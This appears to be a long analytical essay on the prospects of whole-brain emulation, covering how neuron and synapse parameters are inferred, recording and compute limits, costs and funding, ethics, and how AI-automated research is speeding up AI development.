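To run a connectome, a modeller has to set the numbers in the equations for its neurons and synapses. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, lists the main ones: how easily each type of cell fires, how strong a synapse is per contact, how fast cells combine their inputs, and how fast plasticity works. Schons estimates that even one model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values. At 10,000 values per neuron, a model of a mouse brain would have 700 billion, roughly as many as the largest AI models of late 2025 had.

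Some of these values leave traces in dead tissue. According to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, the size of a synapse and the types of cell it joins predict a substantial part of its strength in some classes of neuron. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and an electron micrograph may not reveal whether a synapse is active or silent. Molecular labels narrow the possibilities by showing which receptors are present. They can't show how much of a chemical modulator was acting on the cell at a given moment, and modulators change how readily neurons fire.

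Modellers can instead infer the missing values from recordings. They run the model, compare its activity with the recording, adjust the parameters and repeat, a process called fitting. But very different parameters can fit the same recording, which is sometimes harmless. In the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, for example, doubling the membrane resistance R while halving every input current I leaves the voltage unchanged, so the two versions always behave the same.

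Which version is correct matters when they agree on the existing data but would differ on new data. Suppose neurons A and C always fire together. A might be driving C, or a third neuron, B, might be driving both. Both explanations fit every recording made without intervention, but silencing A would stop C only if A is driving it. A wiring map settles the question if it shows no synapse between A and C. If all three neurons connect to one another, researchers have to do the silencing experiment.

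### Milliseconds and weeks

A neuron's fast responses last from milliseconds to seconds. They include spikes, the currents that cause them, and brief changes at synapses, such as weakening for half a second after heavy use. Researchers have tested the basic equations for decades and can check a prediction immediately with an electrode. The main uncertainty is how much detail a model needs.

Plasticity is slower. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and new ones form while others disappear over days to weeks. One widely used rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength w according to the delay Δt between a spike in the sending neuron and one in the receiving neuron:

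Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first

Δw = −A₋ · exp(−|Δt|/τ₋) if the receiver fires first

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the spikes must be. Such rules reproduce what synapses do under particular laboratory stimulation patterns, but nobody knows how well they describe synapses in a mouse exploring a new cage. Synapses also respond to modulators such as dopamine, the proteins already present, and their own recent history, none of which appears in the equation.

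To learn the true rule for how synapses change, a researcher needs to know the state of a synapse before and after a change, and what happened in between. The imaging methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy the tissue, so they show only one of the two states. Researchers can measure the same synapse repeatedly in cultured cells or brain slices, but those conditions are artificial.

Small mistakes in a plasticity rule also compound. If an error strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% an hour, the synapse would be 18% too strong after a week. At 1% an hour, it would be more than five times as strong as it should be. Real neurons have mechanisms that pull their activity back towards a normal level. A model that included these mechanisms would drift less, but the modeller would have to get them right too.

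According to an informal 2026 estimate, plasticity needs more accurate modelling than fast responses do. Its evidence is that drugs, sleep loss and small genetic differences alter learning and memory, while patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Benzodiazepines, one of its examples, impair memory by strengthening fast inhibition between neurons, so a model with a perfect plasticity rule could still learn badly if its fast responses were slightly wrong.

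### The recording gap

Recordings from living brains are the obvious source of the missing values, and they fall far short of covering a mouse. Schons reports that optical imaging can follow about one million cells at about 20 readings a second. He sets the target for a whole mouse brain at 70 million neurons and 200 readings a second. The ratio is

(70,000,000 × 200) / (1,000,000 × 20) = 14 billion / 20 million = 700

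Missing neurons account for a factor of 70 and slow sampling for a factor of 10. For a human brain, the same calculation gives an 860,000-fold gap.

The figure of 200 is partly a convention, because Zanichelli and colleagues cap every method at 200 readings a second to compare fast electrodes with slower imaging. Timing each spike to the millisecond would take about 1,000 readings a second, which would make the mouse gap 3,500. The ratio also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts. Most recordings last minutes to hours, which is long enough to see many fast responses but too short to see much of plasticity.

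Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, another 700-fold increase would take about 24 years. Electrical recording has grown more slowly, doubling about every seven years according to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. At that rate, the same increase would take 66 years. Physical limits could slow progress further. Brain tissue overheats under strong lasers and scatters light, and although AI can clean up noisy images, it can't recover light that never reached the microscope.

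However, modellers may not need to close the gap. If they could learn from a sample how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, they could apply that knowledge to every neuron on the map. Several groups have tested parts of this idea.

### Equal scores, opposite neurons

In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published models of the fly's visual system with wiring taken from the connectome. They set the unknown parameters by training the models to detect motion, which they assumed was the circuit's purpose, rather than by fitting them to recordings. They then compared the models' neurons with measurements from real flies.

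The group trained its models in sets of 50, so one can see how much the wiring and the task leave undetermined. Liu describes two clusters of trained models in which one type of neuron, T4c, preferred opposite directions of motion. Their average errors on the task were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than 0.4%. A modeller could not have told from the scores alone which cluster resembled a fly, but a recording from a real T4c neuron would show this.

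That example is encouraging in one respect, because a few well-chosen recordings might rule out many wrong models. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* recommends a similar approach for large simulations, in which modellers would first estimate parameters from structure, then readjust them to match broad measurements such as average activity. It cites work by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) on predicting activity in networks whose wiring is known.

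Training on a task is harder to extend to a whole mouse brain. Detecting motion is an obvious task for a visual circuit, but it is much less clear what task would train a model of the hypothalamus to behave like the real one. Parameters that suit one task may also need refitting for another.

### A fly circuit that learns

Liu tested a model of the fly's mushroom body, where the insect learns which smells to seek or avoid, and included plasticity. The connectome supplies the wiring between 685 neurons that carry odour signals, 5,177 Kenyon cells that respond to particular odours, 96 output neurons, and 323 neurons that release dopamine after reward or punishment. A synapse between a Kenyon cell and an output neuron weakens if the Kenyon cell is active when dopamine arrives. The model learned 60 odours one after another, and Liu then scored how accurately it remembered them.

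Liu tried 200 combinations of values for seven unmeasured parameters, running each ten times, and compared the real wiring with shuffled versions. One result held whichever values Liu chose: learning went better when reward and punishment had separate dopamine pathways, as they do in the fly.

Liu also shuffled the Kenyon cells' output connections across subtypes and compared this network with the real one. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher, even when Liu tuned the parameters separately for each network, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with independent measurements from flies.

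The outcome depended on the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to one subtype, α′β′. This subtype makes up about 18% of all Kenyon cells, but imaging suggests it makes up about 44% of the active ones. With the share set to 44%, the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Real flies do learn, so something else in the model must be wrong. A modeller who tuned the share for good performance would have picked a lower value, which would have hidden the error.

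Tuning parameters until the real wiring works also makes that wiring look better than it is. Suppose two wirings are equally good, their scores follow bell curves with standard deviation σ across parameter settings, and the scores have correlation ρ. If a researcher keeps only the settings where the real wiring passes a threshold, its average advantage will be

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

where λ grows as the threshold gets stricter and is about 0.8 when half the settings pass. With σ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the false advantage is 0.04. An AI system that searches through millions of settings could make this problem worse, unless it searches equally hard for settings that suit the alternatives.

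### Predicting a fish's next half-minute

Other researchers set the mechanism aside at first and test how well any model can predict brain activity. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark based on the larval zebrafish that Harvard, Janelia and Google researchers recorded and then scanned. It contains two hours of activity from 71,721 neurons, recorded while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and must predict the next 32 frames, roughly half a minute. Its score is the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded activity.

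Most models beat simple baselines overall, but not always by much. One baseline predicts each neuron's average response to whatever the fish is seeing. When models had only four seconds of activity as input, 53 of 120 runs beat this baseline at the end of the half-minute. The models that analysed each neuron's activity over time gained no clear benefit from information about other neurons, which is odd if the aim is to capture how neurons affect one another. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably contributes to learning and memory.

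A rough count suggests that the connections are hard to infer because the recording has too few frames. With 7,879 frames, a simple linear model has at most 7,879 readings from which to estimate how strongly each of the other 71,720 neurons influences a given cell, or about nine unknowns per reading. If a wiring map showed that the cell had only 500 partners, the readings would far outnumber the unknowns, although the real advantage would be smaller because neighbouring frames are so similar. Once researchers finish the map of this fish, they can test whether it improves the predictions.

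AI systems have also begun to design the models. Google's *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one that writes and revises forecasting programs for the benchmark. In *Aster* (2026), a developer reports that another system produced a model that matched the best human-made one at predicting a single frame ahead, with an error of 0.0182, while using 190 times less computing. The system took about two and a half days to find this model.

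Nobody knows how much better predictions could get. Some brain activity is random, and some depends on smells, touch and internal chemistry that the experimenters didn't control, so even a perfect model would make errors. Published scores are also hard to compare across projects. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a one-step error below 0.02, but its model predicts estimated spike probabilities in different recordings, so this error can't be meaningfully compared with 0.0182.

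The frames are also nearly a second apart. A model could predict them very well without getting a single spike at the right time.

### A fish with a known answer

In a real fish, nobody can check whether a successful model has the right mechanism. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem by using a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. They showed it four patterns of movement and recorded 36 groups of model neurons, taking 400,000 readings a millisecond apart. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote and repeatedly improved programs that predicted the activity. Three of the patterns were used to build and test the programs, and the fourth was held back to test them on unfamiliar movement.

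With no restrictions, the AI found programs that predicted the familiar patterns much better than standard forecasting methods. But these programs failed on the new pattern and implied the wrong connections. When the researchers told the AI which connections existed, but not how strong they were, it found a program that handled the new pattern and recovered the connections' signs and approximate strengths.

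The experiment also showed that a search that scores models only by prediction error can reject the right circuit. Without information about what the fish was seeing, the true circuit made worse predictions than a naive method that assumed activity would stay the same. This happened because the circuit's activity died away without visual input, whereas in the data the input kept it going.

The simulated fish study is the best evidence here that AI plus a wiring map can find a mechanism, but the conditions were very favourable. The researchers knew the sensory input exactly, used a circuit that doesn't learn, and recorded every unit they wanted to model, whereas mouse recordings cover about 1% of the neurons. In the fly vision models, wiring and a task were not enough to determine T4c's preferred direction, so much of the success in the simulated fish probably came from recording every unit.

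*Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (2026) reports that an AI method had similar success without a map, recovering connections and signalling functions from simulated activity alone. The paper leaves time delays, modulators and changing connections to future work, and an emulation that learns needs changing connections most.

### Reading function from tissue

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* proposes a more direct way to use AI. Researchers would measure how a synapse or neuron behaves, then image the same piece of tissue with molecular labels. With enough examples, a model could learn to estimate a synapse's strength and timing from its image. It would give a range of likely values rather than a single number, because an image can't fully determine these properties. Modellers could then apply the model to tissue that nobody had recorded while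 it was alive.

The plan avoids the 700-fold gap because it requires examples of each kind of component, not a recording of every neuron. The paper estimates that researchers would need paired measurements across hundreds of classes and states of synapses and cells, with several interventions for each class. According to the paper, automated methods are approaching the necessary speed. The paired data do not yet exist in standard form at that scale. The MICrONS mouse cortex dataset combines wiring with recordings, but it lacks most of the molecular detail and controlled interventions.

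The paper compares the plan to AlphaFold, an AI system that learned to predict protein structures from a large, standardised collection of structures biologists had already determined by experiment. The comparison supports the idea that AI can learn a difficult biological relationship, but it also shows how much this depends on collecting the examples first.

Even then the method could fail. Some of the chemical changes that set a synapse's strength may disappear after death or not show up with current labels. A model trained on one brain region or species might not work in another. The paper suggests starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out. It says the programme fails if the method doesn't work there.

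### Three ways to find the plasticity rules

According to the informal 2026 estimate, the cheapest way for a very capable AI to work out the rules for learning would be to infer them from coarse measurements such as brain scans. These measurements look hopeless as the main source of evidence, because each one averages thousands to millions of neurons and many different rules would produce the same average.

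A more promising option is to run huge numbers of experiments on cultured neurons. Robots would grow neurons from stem cells in small wells, stimulate them in a chosen chemical environment, fix them after a set time, and image the molecules inside. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100. Imaging destroys the cell, so each measurement captures a single moment, and following a change over ten points in time takes ten wells.

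| Measurements | Microscopes | Rough cost of a one-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1 | $5 million |
| 10⁶ | 60 | $100 million |
| 10⁷ | 600 | $0.5–1 billion |
| 10⁸ | 6,000 | $5–10 billion |

No one knows how many measurements the work would take, but the number multiplies with each variable tested. Testing 1,000 types of neuron with ten stimulation patterns, in ten chemical conditions and at ten points in time, takes a million wells with no repeats. Repeating each test ten times raises that to ten million, and adding ten versions of the neuron's recent history raises it to a hundred million. Far fewer wells would be enough if many types follow the same rules, and AI could help by choosing the most informative combinations.

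Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start, and AI can't do much to shorten that. A laboratory can grow a million wells at once, but if each round's design depends on the previous round's results, four rounds include four to twelve months of waiting for neurons to mature. Neurons in a dish also lack their normal neighbours and inputs, so researchers would still have to check the rules in living animals.

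The third option is to simulate the molecules in a synapse. One published simulation tracked about 1,000 molecules for ten seconds in a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, and used roughly 2,400 processor-core hours. A more complete simulation covering minutes to hours might cost $20,000 to $2 million on graphics processors, so a million of them would cost $20 billion to $2 trillion. Fewer might be enough, because a simulation shows the whole course of a change, while an experiment shows only one moment.

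Better AI could greatly reduce the computing power these simulations need by finding which molecules can safely be left out. This is an advantage over cell culture, where the cells grow at the same speed regardless of the experimenter's ability. But the simulations also need accurate reaction rates and starting concentrations, and somebody has to test their predictions on real synapses. Simulations could replace many experiments, but probably not all.

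### Are the rules already in the data?

An optimist can argue that researchers have barely begun to analyse the data they already have. Neuroscientists have published more than any person can read, and AI can combine that literature with wiring maps. *Neural Circuit Function Inference with LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a method that gives a language model the known functions of some fly neurons and their connections to another cell type, then asks what that cell type does. The method withholds any published function of that cell type so that the model has to infer it from the other information. This produces descriptions rather than the parameters an emulation needs, but they could help researchers choose what to measure next.

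The case against is that better analysis can't create a distinction that the data lack. If M₁ and M₂ are two models of a brain and D is all the existing data, then

P(M₁|D) / P(M₂|D) = [P(D|M₁) / P(D|M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

When both models predict the data equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data give no reason to prefer either. An AI could still favour one because of what it knows about chemistry or other animals, which the last ratio represents. That knowledge may help a lot with the basic electrical properties of neurons, which researchers have studied for decades, but it helps less with plasticity over days, which nobody has measured well in any mammal under natural conditions.

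So the pessimists are probably right about plasticity, but the optimists have a fair case on fast responses. A frozen, generic mouse emulation needs only typical values for each type of cell and connection. With 1,000 types of neuron and 10,000 values for each, it would need ten million values instead of 700 billion. Existing data cover some of these, and researchers know how to collect many of the others. AI could shorten this work considerably by fitting models, reading synapses from images and choosing experiments that distinguish between rival explanations.

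An emulation that learns also needs plasticity rules, and finding them will almost certainly require new experiments. Copying a particular mouse, even as a model that can't learn, would require a way to measure synaptic strength from tissue accurately for individual synapses, not just on average.

A forecast should therefore estimate separate times for working out fast responses and plasticity. AI can reasonably be expected to shorten the analysis for both, but the plasticity estimate should still include time for several rounds of growing neurons and testing the results in animals.

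## Are computing power and money still limits?

An emulation project needs a lot of computing power and money, although neither can make neurons mature faster. Computing power is no longer a serious limit for emulating a mouse brain if the model can ignore individual molecules. For a human brain, it remains a hard engineering problem, but the largest technology companies could probably solve it for a model with fairly simple neurons. Money still limits both mouse and human emulation. The AI industry spends the price of a mouse emulation in about half a day, but nobody appears to have committed that much to building one.

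### Twenty chips for a mouse

Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest model neurons would run on about 20 GPUs, the graphics processors that also run AI models. A human brain would need about 20,000. Memory seems to determine both numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the mouse model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. An H100, a common GPU for AI, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would fill 13 to 25 of them. Its calculations, about 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need only two H100s.

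In a footnote, Schons gives a much higher figure of 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which may be for more detailed neuron models. That would take 75 to 150 H100s. At a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour, running a mouse emulation would therefore cost between $40 and $300 an hour, which a well-funded laboratory could afford.

### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

An informal 2026 estimate uses a more detailed human model, in which each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations and each synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use. The software updates all 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times per simulated second, which in real time takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. AI chips reach their advertised speeds only when multiplying dense tables of numbers, and a brain's connections are too sparse for that. At the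 H100's slower general-purpose speed, the arithmetic would need about 200,000 chips.

Moving the data is even harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips must read the data for all 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, which is about 27 exabytes per second.

| Task | Requirement | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Storing every synapse | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second | 209,000 |
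| Reading every synapse at every step | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second | 9 million |

Most of that reading is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average and nearly all the updates occur when no spike has arrived. Between spikes, each of a synapse's variables decays by a known formula, x(t + Δt) = x(t) · exp(−Δt/τ). The software can therefore ignore the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate its current state in one step. This takes about 100 operations per spike, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

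The neurons still need updating at every step, so the total arithmetic falls by a factor of about 44 at best. The synapses also have to stay in memory while they are inactive, so memory becomes the limit. Learning roughly doubles the memory each synapse needs, but using less precise numbers and deleting very weak synapses would save some. After these adjustments, the informal estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central figure of 20,000. Running 20,000 would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. Nobody has shown that such savings hold across thousands of chips, or that a detailed brain model still works without its weakest synapses.

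### What slowed the Fudan simulation

The 2024 Fudan run is the only real test at this scale. It used 14,000 GPUs and took ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which is 1/120 of natural speed. To make the model fit, the researchers cut synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. If he is right, real neurons average 3,000 to 6,000 synapses. The 170 trillion synapses in the informal estimate average only about 2,000 per neuron, so a human emulation could need up to three times as much memory as that estimate suggests.

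Schons attributes the slow pace mainly to communication. When a model neuron fires, its GPU has to send a signal to the GPUs that hold the neuron's targets, and the cables between them have limited bandwidth. The processors spent much of their time waiting. Adding GPUs gives each one fewer neurons to update, but it also puts more of those neurons' targets on other machines.

Communication also limits how fast an emulation could think. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a model running at N times natural speed must finish each step in 100/N microseconds. If 20,000 H100s share a human brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times natural speed, that leaves nine microseconds for everything else. At ten times, the update alone would take longer than the step allows, even if messages travelled instantly. Testing whether a human emulation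 learns normally over a month would therefore take at least six days, however much money the project had. Communication limits a mouse model on 20 GPUs far less because the chips can sit next to one another.

### How far the conclusion depends on detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap estimates that emulating a human brain at level 5 would take 10²² operations a second. That is about 700 times the informal estimate, presumably because the roadmap assumes many more compartments per neuron. It would need about 150 million H100s, while one projection puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If the requirement scales with the number of neurons, a mouse emulation would need about 125,000 H100s, which is expensive but possible. At level 6, which adds the cell's chemistry, even a mouse emulation would need more than 100 million.

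A forecaster can therefore set the computing delay for a mouse to zero at levels 4 and 5. For a human, the delay is close to zero only if simple spiking neurons or a light version of level 5 is enough. Sandberg's model centres on the roadmap's heavier requirement, which is one reason computing is so often the last prerequisite to be met in the model.

Storing the microscope images could cost more than running the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human, and report methods that compress them up to 128-fold. At that maximum compression and a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $2 million a year for a mouse and $4–5 billion for a human. A human project would probably have to trace each block of tissue and then delete its images,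 so no one could check them later.

### Where the money goes now

Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 5,000 people work in the field, even counting related neuroscience, hardware and software, and fewer than 500 of them work directly on emulation.

The largest recent investment near the field is a reported $500 million round for Flourish, a startup backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, June 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Flourish wants to build AI and has no plan to copy a brain. According to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, the company hopes to discover how the brain learns continuously on so little power. *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars* describes how the founders, Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams, have brought neuroscientists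 and AI researchers together to run biological experiments. The results could help emulation if the company publishes them, but a startup seeking an advantage in AI has good reason to keep them private.

Stanford's new Digital Brain Project would produce a simulation in the sense used here, although it sounds closer to emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans, collected from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are paying, and Stanford won't disclose how much. The scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. The model could become very good at predicting scans, but it would not include a map of anyone's synapses.

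Connectomics attracts smaller sums. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images behind the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, now leads a $19 million effort. He told The Transmitter (*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026) that he wants to serve many biologists with small projects instead of attempting another "Mount Everest" map. That is probably good for biology, but it won't bring a map of a whole mouse brain much closer.

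The main public programme in the United States isn't aiming at emulation either. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) sets out four priorities for the next decade: shared data, therapies that target particular circuits, human neuroscience, and links between neuroscience and AI. It attaches no budget to them. The uncompressed images of a single mouse brain would take up about 80 times as much storage as the nearly 12 petabytes now in the initiative's archives.

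People sometimes compare emulation's needs with the world's spending on basic neuroscience. The informal estimate repeats a figure of about $0.5 billion a year for that spending. This figure is unsuitable for forecasting because the same document elsewhere puts spending on only the part of basic neuroscience relevant to computation at $1–2 billion or $2–4 billion. It puts spending on all neuroscience, most of it research on disease, at about $30 billion.

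### What a billion dollars means to the AI industry

Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon plan to spend a combined $725 billion on capital projects in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026), or about $2 billion a day. Schons's figure of $1 billion for a mouse emulation is 0.14% of that total, or 12 hours of spending. If the mouse costs ten times more, as he thinks it easily could, it would equal five days of spending. A human emulation at $30 billion would equal 15 days, or about five months if that figure is also ten times too low.

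These companies could afford to emulate a mouse brain, but they build data centres because they expect to sell what the data centres produce. Investors do fund neuroscience when they can see a product. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion raised by 31 companies that make brain implants or related devices. Neuralink alone raised $1.24 billion of this, more than Schons thinks a mouse emulation would cost. The index's coverage is partial, so the true total is probably higher.

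If a donor gave the full $1 billion tomorrow, the project would soon have trouble finding people. Over five years, that is $200 million a year, and half of it would pay for 500 staff at $200,000 each, about as many people as now work on emulation worldwide. Schons says much of the skill needed takes years of practice. Engineers from other fields could fill many of the jobs, but the project would spend part of its first year or two training them.

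A forecast should therefore estimate separately when the project will be funded, which depends on the decisions of a few rich people, companies and governments. An AI boom makes early funding more likely because it creates more people who could pay for the project themselves.

### Who would want an emulation?

Medicine has the most money. The NIH roadmap puts US spending on chronic brain disorders at $1.5 trillion a year, and researchers could in principle test treatments on an emulation before trying them on patients. But many drugs act on particular receptors, so a model that tracks only spikes and synaptic strengths can't predict their effects. Drug companies can also test drugs in real brain tissue, which already contains the receptors that an emulation would have to model. Bexorg (2026), a company that tests drugs in human brains donated after death, announced up to $28.3 million from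 a US government health agency, partly to extend its tests from 24 hours to two weeks. Medical funders are therefore more likely to pay for parts of the work, such as maps of diseased circuits, than for a whole emulation.

Basic science has a better reason to want a complete mouse emulation, because experimenters could silence any neuron, record all the others, rewind, and try again. Schons compares such a model to a scientific instrument, and at $1 billion it would cost about as much as some large instruments that governments already fund. Basic science seems to be the most likely source of public money for emulating a generic mouse.

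*Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes technologists exploring everything from freezing brains to uploading memories. People who hope to survive death want to copy a particular individual, so a generic emulation would help them only as a step towards that harder goal. Some of them are rich, though, and a single donor could pay for a mouse emulation.

Researchers worried about advanced AI are also interested in emulation, because they hope that a copied human would have human values from the start, or that copies of trustworthy people could help supervise AI. Schons first became interested for this reason but is now less sure, because AI is advancing quickly. Modellers will probably fill gaps in the data by training the model until it works. This can make an emulation more capable without making it more human, which weakens the reason for trusting it.

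### Would AI make emulations pointless?

A human emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and runs at up to five times natural speed produces an hour of human thought for $8,000 to $40,000, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. The emulation compares even less well with AI, because the 20,000 chips it runs on could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. If AGI arrives first, few employers would choose the emulation.

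The cost could fall if engineers can train a smaller network to imitate an emulation. That network might need roughly the computing power that Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 would probably be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, which was about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or the arithmetic of about 15 H100s. But an imitation that matches the original over the next few seconds might diverge from it over months, and an AI built for the job would probably still be cheaper.

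If AI supplies cheap labour, human emulation loses one large source of money, but the remaining buyers want something else. Neuroscientists want a model of a real brain, and people hoping to be uploaded won't accept a chatbot instead. Demand for a mouse emulation would barely change, because nobody planned to use it for labour.

### Could emulation research speed up AI?

Some people concerned about AI risk want to hold emulation back. They argue that researchers must understand parts of the brain well enough to copy them before they can emulate a whole one, and that AI companies would use those partial results long before anyone had a working human emulation. Research meant to produce a safe, human-like mind would then mostly produce more powerful AI. Flourish's search for a core algorithm shows that investors will pay for this kind of knowledge.

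The usual reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to modern AI. The informal estimate attributes about 3% of current AI progress to neuroscience and treats a $100 million emulation programme as 7% of the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives about 0.2%, which over a year is less than a day of acceleration. Both percentages are little better than guesses. The average could also mislead, because neuroscientists have not yet worked out how brains learn, and finding out might matter far more to AI than any earlier discovery in neuroscience.

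The danger probably differs between milestones. A wiring map and a model of fast responses reveal relatively little about how a brain learns, so a frozen mouse emulation, which cannot learn, should raise less concern than one that can. If funders acted on this worry, they would hold back work on plasticity or keep it secret. That would delay a learning emulation more than a frozen one, though probably not by much if companies such as Flourish pursue the same knowledge privately.

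### Consent and privacy

A mouse project would need the usual approval for animal experiments, and nothing in the NIH roadmap would prevent it. Human emulation faces stricter limits. Doctors can record from single neurons only in tiny areas and in patients who need treatment, so modellers would have to take many parameters from animals or donated tissue. Because the scan is destructive, the donor must already have died or be willing to die for it. The roadmap also lists unsettled questions about who owns brain data, who may see it and what consent should cover, which would matter much more for a file that contained a person's memories.

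Most technical work on emulation doesn't address whether an emulation could suffer. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately exclude ethics and consciousness from their report. This question matters in practice once a team runs a human model for months to check its learning, or for years to train a cheaper copy. Regulators who decided that such a model might be conscious could restrict the long tests needed to show that it works.

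## Would automating AI research speed up laboratory neuroscience?

Automated AI research would probably make a programme of animal experiments two to five times faster, and speed up purely computational work much more. AI already helps at least one company improve its models nearly twice as fast as before. Better models should speed up analysis and planning in every science, but real laboratories have so far measured only modest gains.

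### How AI speeds up AI

Researchers can use an AI model to look for better ways of training AI models. A better method produces a more capable model from the same computing power, and the new model helps find the next improvement. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, this feedback loop can slow down even when AI does all the work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any extra researchers or chips. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, so that it doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. C is the model's capability, and Ȧ is the rate at which A improves. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The condition is

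ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The second term is the feedback loop in which more efficient methods make AI more capable, which in turn helps it find still more efficient methods.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company's models rose 16 points from February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. That is about 9% per point (ln(4)/16), so on this estimate the loop can't yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues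 think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point is growing.

A self-sustaining loop could also stall later. If AI improves only some parts of training, the other parts become the bottleneck. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. Many past improvements in method have helped mainly in larger training runs, so progress from better algorithms may depend on getting more chips.

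### How far the loop has gone

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its model, Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level for 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and no measured area had reached AL5.

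The index measures how the company divides the work, not how fast it goes. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace at that point. A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI and gain little if people then spend their time checking the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

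METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's wider range, which allows for more than statistical error, is 1.3 to 3 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The estimate depends heavily on the method and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

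According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes perhaps 80% of it to AI. If that estimate is right, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which were a new type of model rather than a feedback loop.

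Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and defends the redactions.

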